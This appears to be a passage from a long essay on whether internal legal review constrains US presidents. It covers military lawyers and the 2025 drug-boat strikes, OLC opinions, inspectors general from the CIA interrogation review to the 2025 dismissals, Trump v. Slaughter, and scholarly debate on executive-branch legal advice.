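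In 2004, after the interrogation dispute, Congress banned interference with military lawyers' advice through a separate statute for each service. The ban applies even to the defense secretary. It covers both the advice a judge advocate general gives the service's leaders and the advice judge advocates in the field give their commanders. But the statutes don't require commanders to ask for advice or follow it, and they set no penalty for interference.

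Military lawyers cannot stop a commander from ordering an air strike. Congress could have given them that power, since it has given staff judge advocates a veto over general courts-martial, the military's most serious kind of trial. A commander cannot send a case to a general court-martial unless his staff judge advocate advises in writing that there is probable cause to believe the accused committed the offence.

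### From a plan to a strike

Suppose the president wants to destroy rockets that a militia keeps in a warehouse in a foreign town. He would normally ask the combatant command for that region, the headquarters in charge of US forces there, for a concept of operations. Just Security explains that this document describes the mission, its objective and the forces needed. While the interagency lawyers' group considers whether the United States may use force at all, judge advocates at the command review the plan as it develops and help write the rules of engagement. If the president approves, the defense secretary sends the command an execute order.

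Intelligence analysts then have to show that the warehouse holds the rockets. Rules of engagement commonly require "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. The analysts also check the warehouse against a list of protected places, such as hospitals and mosques.

Trained staff, who are usually not lawyers, estimate a strike's collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and their property. At the first of the military method's five levels, they check whether any civilian buildings are within range of the blast. If there are, they work through ways to reduce the harm, such as a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. At the fifth level, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, based on how many people are likely to be in the nearby buildings at that hour. If the estimate is above a limit set for the operation,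 the commander has to send the decision to someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than about 30 civilians needed Donald Rumsfeld's approval.

The judge advocate uses this information to advise whether the warehouse is a military target, whether the rules of engagement allow this commander to attack it, and whether he has taken the precautions he reasonably can. The lawyer also advises whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander expects to gain. This last requirement, called proportionality, has no formula. Four expected deaths might be acceptable if the militia is about to fire the rockets at a city, but unacceptable if the warehouse contains only some empty launchers. A lawyer can tell the commander that no reasonable officer would think a strike proportionate, but in a closer case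 the lawyer will probably say that the law leaves the choice to the commander.

The commander then orders the strike, changes it or calls it off. All of this can take days for a planned attack. Troops under fire may have a few minutes and may have to apply the rules of engagement without speaking to a lawyer.

### When advice works as a veto

The law professor Laura Dickinson studied how much influence judge advocates have in practice. For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), she interviewed judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and compared their accounts with research on how organisations get people to follow rules. She concluded that lawyers are more likely to secure compliance if they:

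- work closely with the people they advise;
- understand the rules and are committed to them;
- have their own hierarchy, separate from the commander's; and
- can bring about rewards or punishments.

These conditions plausibly strengthen advice that has no binding force. A lawyer who joins the planning early can suggest a lawful way to reach the same goal, so the commander seldom hears a flat no. If the commander resists, the lawyer can call the senior lawyer at the next headquarters up, who can raise the problem with the commander there. That higher commander can forbid the strike. An officer who attacks after his own lawyer has called the attack illegal will also find it hard to claim later that he made an honest mistake.

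Interviews like Dickinson's are better evidence of how lawyers influence decisions than of how often they succeed. Her interviewees were describing their own work, and they may have more readily remembered the times a commander listened than the times he didn't. They had also served in wars that Congress had authorised, so they could argue about particular targets without having to question the war.

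A military lawyer's advice may be enough to stop a strike on a senior enemy leader. In a well-known October 2001 story in The New Yorker, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that General Tommy Franks, who was running the war in Afghanistan, had declined to bomb a building where officers thought the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, was sheltering. Hersh's unnamed sources said Franks held back because his judge advocate objected.

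A military lawyer's advice probably comes closest to a veto when the lawyer points out that the commander lacks the authority to order a strike, for instance because the expected deaths exceed the number he may approve. A commander who goes ahead anyway is disobeying his own superiors. The lawyer's advice is weakest when those superiors have ordered the strike and a more senior lawyer has already declared it legal.

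### The duty to refuse

A soldier does not always have to obey an illegal order, and sometimes must not. Under the military's rules, a court may infer that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys the order does so at his own risk. That inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 people at My Lai. Calley said he had been following orders, but a military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973. It held that obedience was no excuse if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful.

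That standard protects soldiers who could not have known better, but it also makes the duty to refuse very narrow, because the illegality must be obvious to an ordinary person. A service member probably cannot rely on even several persuasive articles by international lawyers about why a campaign is illegal.

Military courts are also reluctant to let soldiers challenge the decision to deploy them. In 1995 an Army medic, Michael New, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia, partly because he considered the deployment illegal. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying an order, and he lost his appeal in 2001. A soldier usually learns whether he was right to refuse an order only after he has risked his career and perhaps his freedom.

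A person who carries out an order faces more legal risk than the president who gives it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers and presumptive immunity for their other official acts. The former government lawyers writing in Just Security note that it is unclear whether this immunity extends at all to subordinates. They think judge advocates' advice has therefore become more important.

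An OLC opinion makes refusal even harder. It gives people who obey practical protection from prosecution, and it is difficult to call an order patently illegal when the Justice Department has approved it. Maurer thinks Executive Order 14215 worsens the problem because it makes the president's legal interpretations controlling. In his view, if Trump ordered commandos to kidnap a drug lord's teenage daughter and declared the order lawful, their senior judge advocate could not advise them to disobey. That seems to follow from a literal reading of the executive order. But an executive order can't repeal criminal law, and a court could still reject the president's interpretation afterwards.

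### The objection from Southern Command

The Trump administration's attacks on suspected drug boats are the most important recent test of these lawyers' influence. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised the military to use force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an execute order for lethal strikes on boats. The order reportedly did not require forces to positively identify anyone on board before attacking, according to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York. The strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September and later expanded to the eastern Pacific. By 30 September 2026 they had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026).

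The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but outside one, killing someone on suspicion of smuggling cocaine is very hard to distinguish from murder. Maurer argues that officials who defended the strikes as consistent with the law of war had not first addressed whether that law applied. He thinks it did not, because Congress had not authorised a war and international law does not treat drug trafficking as an armed attack.

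At least one senior military lawyer reportedly objected to the strikes in advance. NBC News reported on 19 November 2025 that the top judge advocate at Southern Command, the combatant command in charge of the Caribbean operation, had raised legal concerns in August, and that more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, then overruled him. Common Dreams, citing NBC, names him as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. According to The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, he was concerned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings.

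NBC had six unnamed sources, according to DigitPatrox's copy of the story, *Top military lawyer raised legal concerns about boat strikes*: two senior officials, two former senior officials and two senior congressional aides. Six is a good number for a story about secret legal advice, though some of the sources may have learned about it from the same person.

According to The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth’s Own Lawyers Sound the Alarm on Trump’s Drug Boat Killings*, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Wall Street Journal that no Pentagon lawyers with knowledge of the strikes had raised concerns about their legality. Parnell probably meant to include a lawyer in Miami who objected before the strikes began, although a very literal reading of his statement would not. If he did, either he or NBC's sources were wrong. The Journal and CNN had also reported objections from lawyers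 inside the department, which makes a blanket denial harder to believe.

It is also unclear how much the administration consulted the military's lawyers. The press reported that it had shut them out. But according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive*, Charles Young, a former acting general counsel of the Defense Department, told a Senate committee that an interagency working group of lawyers had produced the OLC opinion. Both accounts could be accurate, since the group may have included the Pentagon's political appointees but not the career and uniformed lawyers who know most about targeting.

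OLC issued its written opinion on 5 September, three days after the first strike. If Justice Department officials overruled the colonel in August, they must have relied on something else, perhaps oral advice or a draft. The opinion is still secret. According to a bar complaint described in Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*, it is 49 pages long and signed by OLC's head, T. Elliot Gaiser. Media reports say it also claims to protect participants in the strikes from prosecution.

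The colonel could do little more once OLC had decided. He was well placed to give legal advice, as the chief legal adviser to the commander in charge of the region, and he had reportedly objected before anyone died. But he was questioning the campaign as a whole, and on that question OLC outranked every lawyer in the Defense Department. Just Security notes reports that the head of Southern Command was stepping down after he too expressed concern about the legality of the operations.

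### The second strike on 2 September

After the first missile hit the boat on 2 September, two men clung to the wreckage. Admiral Frank Bradley then ordered another strike, which killed them. Bradley led Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for some of the military's most secret missions. Before giving the order, he sought advice from the command's top lawyer, an Army colonel, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). According to unnamed sources, she considered the strike lawful.

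The Defense Department's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Steven Lepper, a retired general who had been the Air Force's second-highest-ranking uniformed lawyer, said the second strike violated the laws of war (Bennett and Sagalyn, 2025, *That 2nd strike was a violation of the laws of war*).

Defenders of the strike disputed the facts more than the rule. The law of war protects shipwrecked people only if they refrain from hostile acts. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator who watched a video of the attack, said the men had been trying to right a boat full of drugs so they could stay in the fight. Six people who saw the video told The Intercept that the survivors were shipwrecked, helpless or clearly in distress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also watched the video and said the strike broke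 the military's own standards.

Cotton's defence makes sense only if moving cocaine counts as fighting, and the lawyer's advice on that question depended on a decision that others had already made. Lawfare argues that nobody can assess the second strike separately from the theory behind the whole campaign. If there was no armed conflict, the first strike was illegal too, and the men's efforts to save the boat were irrelevant. If the lawyer had to assume that there was an armed conflict and that a drug shipment was a military target, she could at least have argued that two men trying to save the shipment were still taking part in the fighting.

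Her position was very different from the Southern Command colonel's. The commander asked for her view on a specific target at the moment of decision, which is what the rules after My Lai were meant to ensure. If the reports are right, she approved the strike. A lawyer in the operations centre protects civilians only if the lawyer is willing to say no, and the lawyer's approval makes it much harder for anyone else in the room to refuse.

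Some service members have looked for advice elsewhere. The Orders Project, a nonpartisan group that helps troops with questions about unlawful orders, had received many more calls in the previous three months, according to WBHM's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes*. Official legal approval apparently had not settled the matter for these callers.

### The lawsuit for the opinion

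The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested OLC's opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2025 and sued in December. The government argued that the opinion was confidential legal advice. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the court that legal advice was "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force.

Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected much of this on 30 September 2026. Agencies can usually keep legal advice secret, but not if they adopt it as their "working law", the rules they actually apply. He found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its effective law and policy on the boat strikes. That seems right. The opinion came after the execute order and so did not start the campaign, but officials repeatedly cited it to show that the strikes could continue.

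The opinion might still fall under a separate privilege for communications with the president. The government can lose this privilege if it shares a document outside the president's circle of advisers for purposes other than informing his decisions. Engelmayer ordered the government to tell him, privately if it wished, the name of everyone who had seen the opinion. The government refused and asked him to reconsider, arguing that sharing the opinion within the executive branch could never waive the privilege. On 27 October he declined to reconsider and called the government's arguments "baseless".

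The government filed a new declaration and another brief on 10 November. By 18 November, the last date on the docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, the judge had not ordered the government to release the opinion. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that he was still considering the presidential privilege in November.

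To keep the opinion secret under the privilege, the government has to show that very few people have read it. Earl Matthews, the Defense Department's general counsel, swore that access within the department was limited to senior leaders "or their legal counsel". If so, many of the judge advocates who advise on individual boats have probably never read the legal argument their advice depends on. The NSA's lawyers were in much the same position with Stellar Wind.

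### The dismissals and the reviews

Sources disagree about how many judge advocates general Hegseth fired in February 2025, six months before the first boat strike. Defense One (2026) says he fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Just Security and Maurer count only the Army and Air Force, and Just Security says the Navy's post had been vacant since late 2024, with an acting officer filling in. Hegseth had announced he was seeking nominees for all three posts, which probably explains the confusion.

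Hegseth said the officers he fired were "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". A lawyer asked to approve an illegal order is supposed to be a roadblock, though an elected president is entitled to lawyers who help him do lawful things, and even the former OLC lawyers warned against unnecessary obstruction in their 2004 principles. According to Just Security, CNN reported that the Army's judge advocate general had questioned the legality of some of Trump's policies before Hegseth dismissed him. If that was why, Hegseth punished him for giving the advice that Congress had tried to protect. The 2004 statutes forbid interference with a judge advocate general's advice, but they don't stop the administration from replacing him.

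The dismissals weaken at least two of the conditions that Dickinson identified. A separate legal hierarchy gives a captain in the field much less support if the general who heads it can lose his job for objecting. Lawyers may also become less willing to press the rules on a commander if they expect that doing so will end their careers. This is hard to prove, because a lawyer's decision not to object leaves no record. A month after the firings, Hegseth commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's judge advocate corps, and by September 2025 the administration planned to have 600 judge advocates work temporarily as immigration judges.

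On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered a wider reorganisation in *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). Each service had 45 days to decide which legal work needed a uniformed lawyer and which should go to the civilians under its general counsel, and then six months to make the changes. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Hegseth said legal offices had grown "bloated" and "duplicative" over more than 20 years and had blurred the lines of authority. He wanted to judge them by whether they made the military more lethal.

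Current and former judge advocates told Defense One they feared Hegseth would gut legal oversight of the administration's actions (*Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs*, 2026). Sean Timmons, a critic of Hegseth's review of judge advocates, thought its purpose was to "thin out the ranks considerably" and push people into retirement (Federal News Network, *DoD launches review of legal offices*, 2026).

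Under the plan, judge advocates would keep their role in targeting and concentrate on warfighting, military justice and the law of armed conflict, while civilians would take over other work. There is a decent case for that division, since a contract dispute doesn't obviously need an officer in uniform. The critics' better argument is about experience and independence. A corps that loses many of its senior people has fewer lawyers confident enough to contradict a general, and the general counsels who would gain work and influence are political appointees.

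The review, which had a deadline, led to a second one with no deadline. In May Hegseth told Matthews, the department's chief civilian lawyer, to convene a special panel for an "ongoing, long-term" review of the whole military legal system, according to the transcript in STARRS's *Secretary Hegseth Announces Department-Wide Review of the Military Legal System*. He said that judge advocates deserved the best training and well-resourced organisations, and that commanders needed reliable advice.

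### What Congress did

Congress has had more access to OLC's opinion than the public has, but has done little with it. In mid-November 2025 the administration let members and their staff read it. One senator said that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". A resolution to stop the strikes had already failed in the Senate, despite support from at least two Republicans, Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski.

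The Just Security article also recommends that Congress strengthen the judge advocates by requiring the services' top lawyers to hold three-star rank. The law now permits that rank but doesn't require it. The change is meant to make these lawyers senior enough to join the most sensitive discussions. It might have helped in August 2025 if the main problem was that nobody consulted the military's lawyers, but it would not have helped a lawyer whom OLC had overruled.

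In November 2026 the House was moving towards a vote on impeaching Hegseth, and one of the proposed articles concerned the boat strikes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*. Trump had also nominated Gaiser to be a federal judge in Texas, which gave senators a chance to demand the opinion he had signed. Senators had made a similar demand in 2014, when Barack Obama nominated David Barron, the former acting head of OLC, to an appeals court. On the eve of the confirmation vote, the Obama administration handed over Barron's secret opinion on killing American citizens in Yemen.

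On 18 November Senator John Cornyn, a Republican from Texas, blocked a committee vote on Gaiser. He said he objected because Gaiser was not from Texas and had little trial experience.

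## What can inspectors general check?

Senators had to use a judicial nomination to press for the legal opinion on the boat strikes. Congress created inspectors general partly so that it would learn of misconduct inside agencies without this kind of bargaining. Inspectors general can read their agencies' records and tell Congress what they find. They can't stop or reverse a decision, and agencies may lawfully reject their recommendations.

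### The 1978 act

Jimmy Carter signed the Inspector General Act in October 1978. The act placed inspectors general in twelve agencies, and the government now has more than seventy. It requires the president to choose them for their integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation, and to ignore their politics.

Suppose someone reports that managers at a veterans' hospital are falsifying its waiting lists. The department's inspector general decides whether to investigate. The secretary supervises him but normally can't stop him from opening or finishing an investigation. His staff can read the hospital's records and subpoena documents from a contractor. Most inspectors general can't subpoena testimony, though, so a manager who has resigned can usually refuse to talk. If the staff find evidence of a crime, the inspector general must tell the attorney general, who decides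 whether to prosecute. Otherwise he writes a report and recommends changes.

An inspector general also reports to the department's secretary every six months, and the secretary has thirty days to send that report to Congress. The secretary can add comments but can't edit the report. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the deadline is seven days. A few department heads, including the defense secretary, may block an investigation to protect national security, but they have to tell Congress. The CIA's inspector general works under a separate 1989 law with similar rules.

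OLC, part of Carter's own Justice Department, had objected to this design in February 1977. It advised that inspectors general would have conflicting obligations to the president and Congress, and that Congress could not require a president to explain why he had removed one. Congress kept both the dual obligations and the requirement to explain removals.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can also limit what inspectors general see. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, although the Inspector General Act provided for his access to all of them. In July 2015 OLC largely supported the FBI, concluding that other laws restricted his access to wiretap, grand jury and credit information. That opinion bound him within the executive branch, but he could complain to Congress, which amended the act in December 2016 to strengthen his access.

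### The CIA's interrogations

John Helgerson's review of the CIA's secret interrogations is the best-known example of what an inspector general can find. In January 2003 the agency's head of operations asked him to investigate reports that officers had used unauthorised techniques on a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some CIA employees had also told Helgerson's office that they feared the agency was violating human rights.

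Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people and watched the CIA's videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. His review, finished in May 2004, found that interrogators had waterboarded Zubaydah at least 83 times and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. They had also used far more water than OLC's 2002 memo described. An officer had threatened Nashiri with a handgun and a power drill, and interrogators had told Mohammed that they would kill his children if there was another attack. Helgerson accepted that the programme had produced useful intelligence but thought it was hard to tell how much the harsh techniques had contributed.

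His access to the tapes turned out to be especially valuable because the CIA destroyed them in November 2005.

The review had some effect within weeks. On 27 May Goldsmith advised the CIA not to use the waterboard while OLC studied Helgerson's findings. On 4 June the CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended all harsh techniques. As far as the public record shows, the CIA never waterboarded anyone again, but it had last done so in March 2003, more than a year before the review. The scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which broke in April 2004, probably also made officials more cautious.

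But Helgerson had also recommended that the CIA get a new written opinion from the Justice Department. The agency resumed some harsh techniques that summer, and OLC kept approving them. An inspector general can show that officers went beyond what lawyers approved, but the agency can respond by asking the lawyers to approve more.

The public did not see most of the review until August 2009, after the ACLU had sued for it. Holder opened his investigation of the interrogations the day it was released. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden had ordered an inquiry into how Helgerson's office treated the officers it examined, and Helgerson agreed to changes that included an ombudsman to hear their complaints. An inquiry ordered by the head of the agency can easily look like a warning to the inspector general, although officers under investigation do need some protection from unfair treatment.

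### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 a CIA officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, that Donald Trump was using his office to get foreign help in the 2020 election. The complaint centred on a 25 July phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden and his son.

A 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible and raises an "urgent concern". If he finds both, the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent on 26 August, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, who consulted OLC.

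OLC concluded on 3 September that Maguire did not have to send the complaint to Congress. The law covers serious problems with an "intelligence activity" under the director's authority, and OLC reasoned that a president's diplomatic call was not one. This was a plausible reading of the wording, but more than 60 inspectors general asked OLC to withdraw or change its opinion. They argued that the law left it to the inspector general to decide whether a complaint was urgent, and that whistleblowers would stop coming forward if the Justice Department could overrule him.

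Atkinson disagreed with OLC but considered himself bound by its opinion, so he did not give Congress the complaint. On 9 September he told the committees only that it existed and that Maguire had not forwarded it. That notice prompted the House committee's chairman to demand the complaint. Reporters learned what it was about, and on 25 September the White House released its record of the call. Maguire gave the committees the complaint that day.

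The exposure led to Trump's impeachment that December, and it may also have changed his conduct. His administration had been withholding about $391 million in military aid from Ukraine and released it on 11 September, two days after Atkinson's letter. But members of both parties had been pressing for the aid, and House committees had announced their own investigation on 9 September, so the letter was at most part of the reason.

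The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2020. On 3 April he told Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The law required thirty days' notice, but the administration immediately put Atkinson on leave for that period. Atkinson said it was hard not to think that Trump had dismissed him for doing his job. That explanation became more plausible the next day, when Trump told reporters that Atkinson had handled the complaint badly.

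### The dismissals of January 2025

The 1978 act let the president remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress what it was. Ronald Reagan removed all of Carter's inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired several. In 2008 Congress required the president to give his reasons thirty days before a removal, so members could object while the inspector general was still in office.

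Citing "loss of confidence" turned out to satisfy that rule. In 2022, after Trump's first-term dismissals, Congress required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general, according to Law & Crime. It also restricted placing inspectors general on leave during the notice period. The president could still remove an inspector general over a policy disagreement if he was willing to say so.

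On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress first. AccessWDUN (2025) reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the dismissals included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Eight of the 17 sued.

In her ruling of 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the act and thought there were "compelling arguments" for reinstating the plaintiffs (FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*). But a court can order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm. Trump could have notified Congress as soon as the plaintiffs returned and removed them again thirty days later, and she wrote that losing thirty days of work "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order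 to Resume Work* (2025)).

Reyes did not decide whether the act's limits on removal were constitutional. She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the plaintiffs got a finding that the president had broken the statute but no final judgment. Her reasoning makes the notice rule very hard to enforce, because the rule delays a removal by only thirty days, which she considered too short to justify reinstatement. The plaintiffs may still win back pay, but the president would not have to pay it himself.

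The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows no appeal from Reyes's ruling on the docket as of 22 July 2026. After *Slaughter*, she told both sides to prepare to ask for judgment without a trial and scheduled a preliminary conference for late August.

Meanwhile, between March and May 2025, Trump nominated new inspectors general for four of the eight plaintiffs' agencies, according to the Clearinghouse. His nominee for the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman. Cheryl Mason, whom the Senate confirmed as inspector general for Veterans Affairs that July, had been an adviser to the secretary whose department she would now investigate. Both backgrounds are awkward for an office that Congress wanted to keep out of politics, though neither proves that someone will be a poor inspector general.

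### What *Slaughter* decided

Chief Justice John Roberts started with the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president. In 1787 most state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers rejected that model. Since a president's officers use his power, not their own, Roberts concluded that the presidency includes the power to remove them at will and that Congress can't take it away.

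He found support in what Congress did in 1789, when it created the first departments. Some members thought the Senate should have to approve removals, and others thought Congress could choose the rule for each office. James Madison argued that the Constitution already gave the president the power to remove officials. The House then deleted wording that might have seemed to grant that power and substituted a clause that assumed the president had it. The Supreme Court relied on this history in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it held that Woodrow Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

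Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that their work was closer to that of a legislature or a court. Roberts replied that the commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, all of which later decisions had treated as executive work. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

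Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founding generation had disagreed about it, according to the Congressional Research Service. She wrote that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

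The majority did not mention inspectors general, and it struck down a kind of protection they never had. The president needs a reason to remove an inspector general, but any reason will do. The remaining question is whether Congress can make him wait thirty days and explain himself. He can normally dismiss an official removable "at will" immediately and without explanation, and Roberts quoted Madison's view that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" the removal power. But a duty to give reasons leaves the decision with the president and makes his responsibility for it clearer, which is what the majority said it wanted. The duty to explain therefore seems easier to defend than the delay.

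Inspectors general might also rely on a short passage in which Roberts left some offices out of the ruling. He noted that an earlier case had treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possibly just helping Congress to legislate. Inspectors general mostly investigate and inform, but they do so inside executive departments, under a secretary's supervision, and many of their agents can make arrests. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". A protected watchdog may therefore be safest outside the executive branch, where the Government Accountability Office already audits agencies for Congress. However, an outside auditor would probably find it harder to get access to something like the CIA's tapes.

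*Slaughter* also makes it unlikely that Congress could protect the head of OLC or a department's general counsel from dismissal, because they help carry out the law under the president's direction and so fall well within the majority's reasoning. Protections for less senior officials are more likely to survive. In July 2026 a district judge upheld protections for what the Constitution calls inferior officers, who work under other appointees, in the first such ruling after *Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). But Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language about "subordinates" was "extraordinarily broad". In November a federal appeals court was still considering how *Slaughter* affects members of two small government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies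 after Slaughter ruling*).

### Can a watchdog work if the president can fire it?

The unitary-executive argument for free removal is partly that a president who can't dismiss an official can deny blame for that official's failures. He also has to work with people he doesn't trust, and Ulysses Grant asked what faith a president could put in "officials forced upon him". That lack of trust is a real problem with an inspector general, who can read a department's most sensitive files.

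The majority also argued that officials independent of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. This seems especially relevant to inspectors general, since the law requires them to report to Congress. A president might reasonably suspect that some of them are working for his opponents. Even Eric Soskin, a Transportation Department inspector general whom Trump dismissed in January 2025, filed a brief supporting the government against his former colleagues. The State of Florida (2025) and 19 other states also filed a brief supporting the government.

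The framers' worries about councils apply less closely. Charles Pinckney warned in 1787 that an able council would thwart the president and that he would "shelter himself" behind a weak one. The "golden shield" of an OLC opinion looks like a modern version of that shelter, but presidents have always been free to fire the lawyers who provide it.

The UnPopulist accepts that there is "a certain logic" to presidential control, but argues that the modern executive branch is so large and powerful that it needs an internal separation of powers. The Center for Progressive Reform's *What Critics of the Unitary Executive Missed* makes a similar argument about internal guardrails, saying that civil servants have little protection from political dismissal if the president controls the agency that is supposed to protect them. Greenblatt, who was the Interior Department's inspector general until Trump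 dismissed him in January 2025, makes the same point about his old job in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, where he calls independence "essential" to oversight.

This reply is right about the danger, but it goes too far if it means that a removable inspector general can't do anything. Presidents have always been able to remove inspectors general, and Helgerson's review and the report on Stellar Wind both came from officials without secure tenure. Their main protection was the political damage a president would suffer for firing them. That damage was probably much smaller by January 2025, when Trump dismissed 17 at once and the Senate went on to confirm replacements.

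The threat of dismissal also matters more in some investigations than in others. A president has much more reason to care about a complaint against himself than about a hospital's waiting lists. Firing Atkinson couldn't undo what Congress had already learned, but it showed his successors that a similar letter might get them fired. Appointing a friendly replacement is likely to be even more effective, because an inspector general who doesn't want to embarrass the president can decide not to investigate.

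## Does internal legal review constrain presidents?

Legal review constrains a president only if he acts differently because of it, and outsiders can rarely see whether he did. If an aide drops an idea after phoning a government lawyer, there may be no record of it. Scholars disagree about whether internal review works partly because they disagree about how often such calls stop an idea.

### The scholarly dispute

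Goldsmith gave an optimistic account in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that after the September 11 attacks an unusual number of people were watching the president, including government lawyers, inspectors general, judges, members of Congress, reporters and human rights groups. As evidence he pointed to Barack Obama, who had criticised Bush's counterterrorism policies but kept many of them after taking office. Goldsmith argued that Obama could do this because scrutiny had forced Bush to change the policies that were hardest to defend by 2009. On this account, a government lawyer doesn't have to win the argument alone, because the lawyer's doubts may end up in an inspector general's report, and a reporter or a judge may act on them.

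Morrison's argument that legal review constrains presidents depends more on OLC's own practices. He thinks OLC limits presidents because it usually follows its precedents and tries to give its best view of the law. In 2011 he defended this position against Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor.

In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), Ackerman argued that OLC was too close to the president to check him. The president picks its head. The White House counsel is even closer to him and doesn't need the Senate's approval. Ackerman expected lawyers in these jobs to keep writing impressive opinions supporting whatever the president wanted, so he blamed the torture memos on the design of the offices as well as on the lawyers who wrote them. He proposed a tribunal of nine judges inside the executive branch, serving staggered twelve-year terms. The tribunal would be very hard to defend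 after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could not remove its judges at will.

Morrison replied that Ackerman had generalised from a few notorious opinions and underrated OLC's professional norms. Many scholars shared Morrison's hopes for OLC. Pearlstein says they came to champion such offices as a way to prevent illegal presidential acts, partly because lawyers have professional ethics that don't depend on the president.

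Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), thought both sides paid too much attention to law. They argued that legal limits do little to restrain a modern president, and that elections, public opinion and his need for credibility do much more. On this view, Bush backed down in 2004 because losing his attorney general and FBI director in an election year would have done him too much political damage.

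That is probably right about Bush's motives, but it doesn't make the law irrelevant. The resignations would have been so damaging because the officials would have been resigning over illegality. But Posner and Vermeule's argument implies that a legal objection will have little force if the president's supporters don't mind him breaking the law.

Two other scholars focused on how legal review is organised. Cornelia Pillard, a former OLC deputy who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that executive branch lawyers rely too heavily on what courts have said or would say. This is a problem when courts stay out of a dispute for reasons unrelated to whether the president is right. *Toward Restoring Rule-of-Law Norms* lists several such reasons, including judges' deference to the president and the lack of a plaintiff with standing. A lawyer who only predicts lawsuits could conclude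 that an action is legal because the president is unlikely to be sued over it.

Renan thinks legal review has always been one of the tools presidents use to govern, and that formal, court-like opinions had only a "brief heyday". She therefore disputes the idea that OLC was once an outside check that has since decayed. If she is right, making OLC more like a court might not help much, because a president who found it too strict could take his hardest questions to other lawyers, as Obama did over Libya.

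### Why approval rates mislead

In *The Partiality Norm* (2018), Adoree Kim examined whether OLC favours presidents. She collected 123 OLC opinions advising presidents and 79 advising agencies. For each, she recorded the subject, whether OLC approved the proposed action, and what happened to the action afterwards.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved the vast majority of presidents' proposals but only half of agencies'. The gap appeared both during and outside national crises, and it persisted when Kim accounted for the president's broader powers in foreign affairs and the narrower authority that statutes give agencies. She concluded that OLC may systematically defer to presidents.

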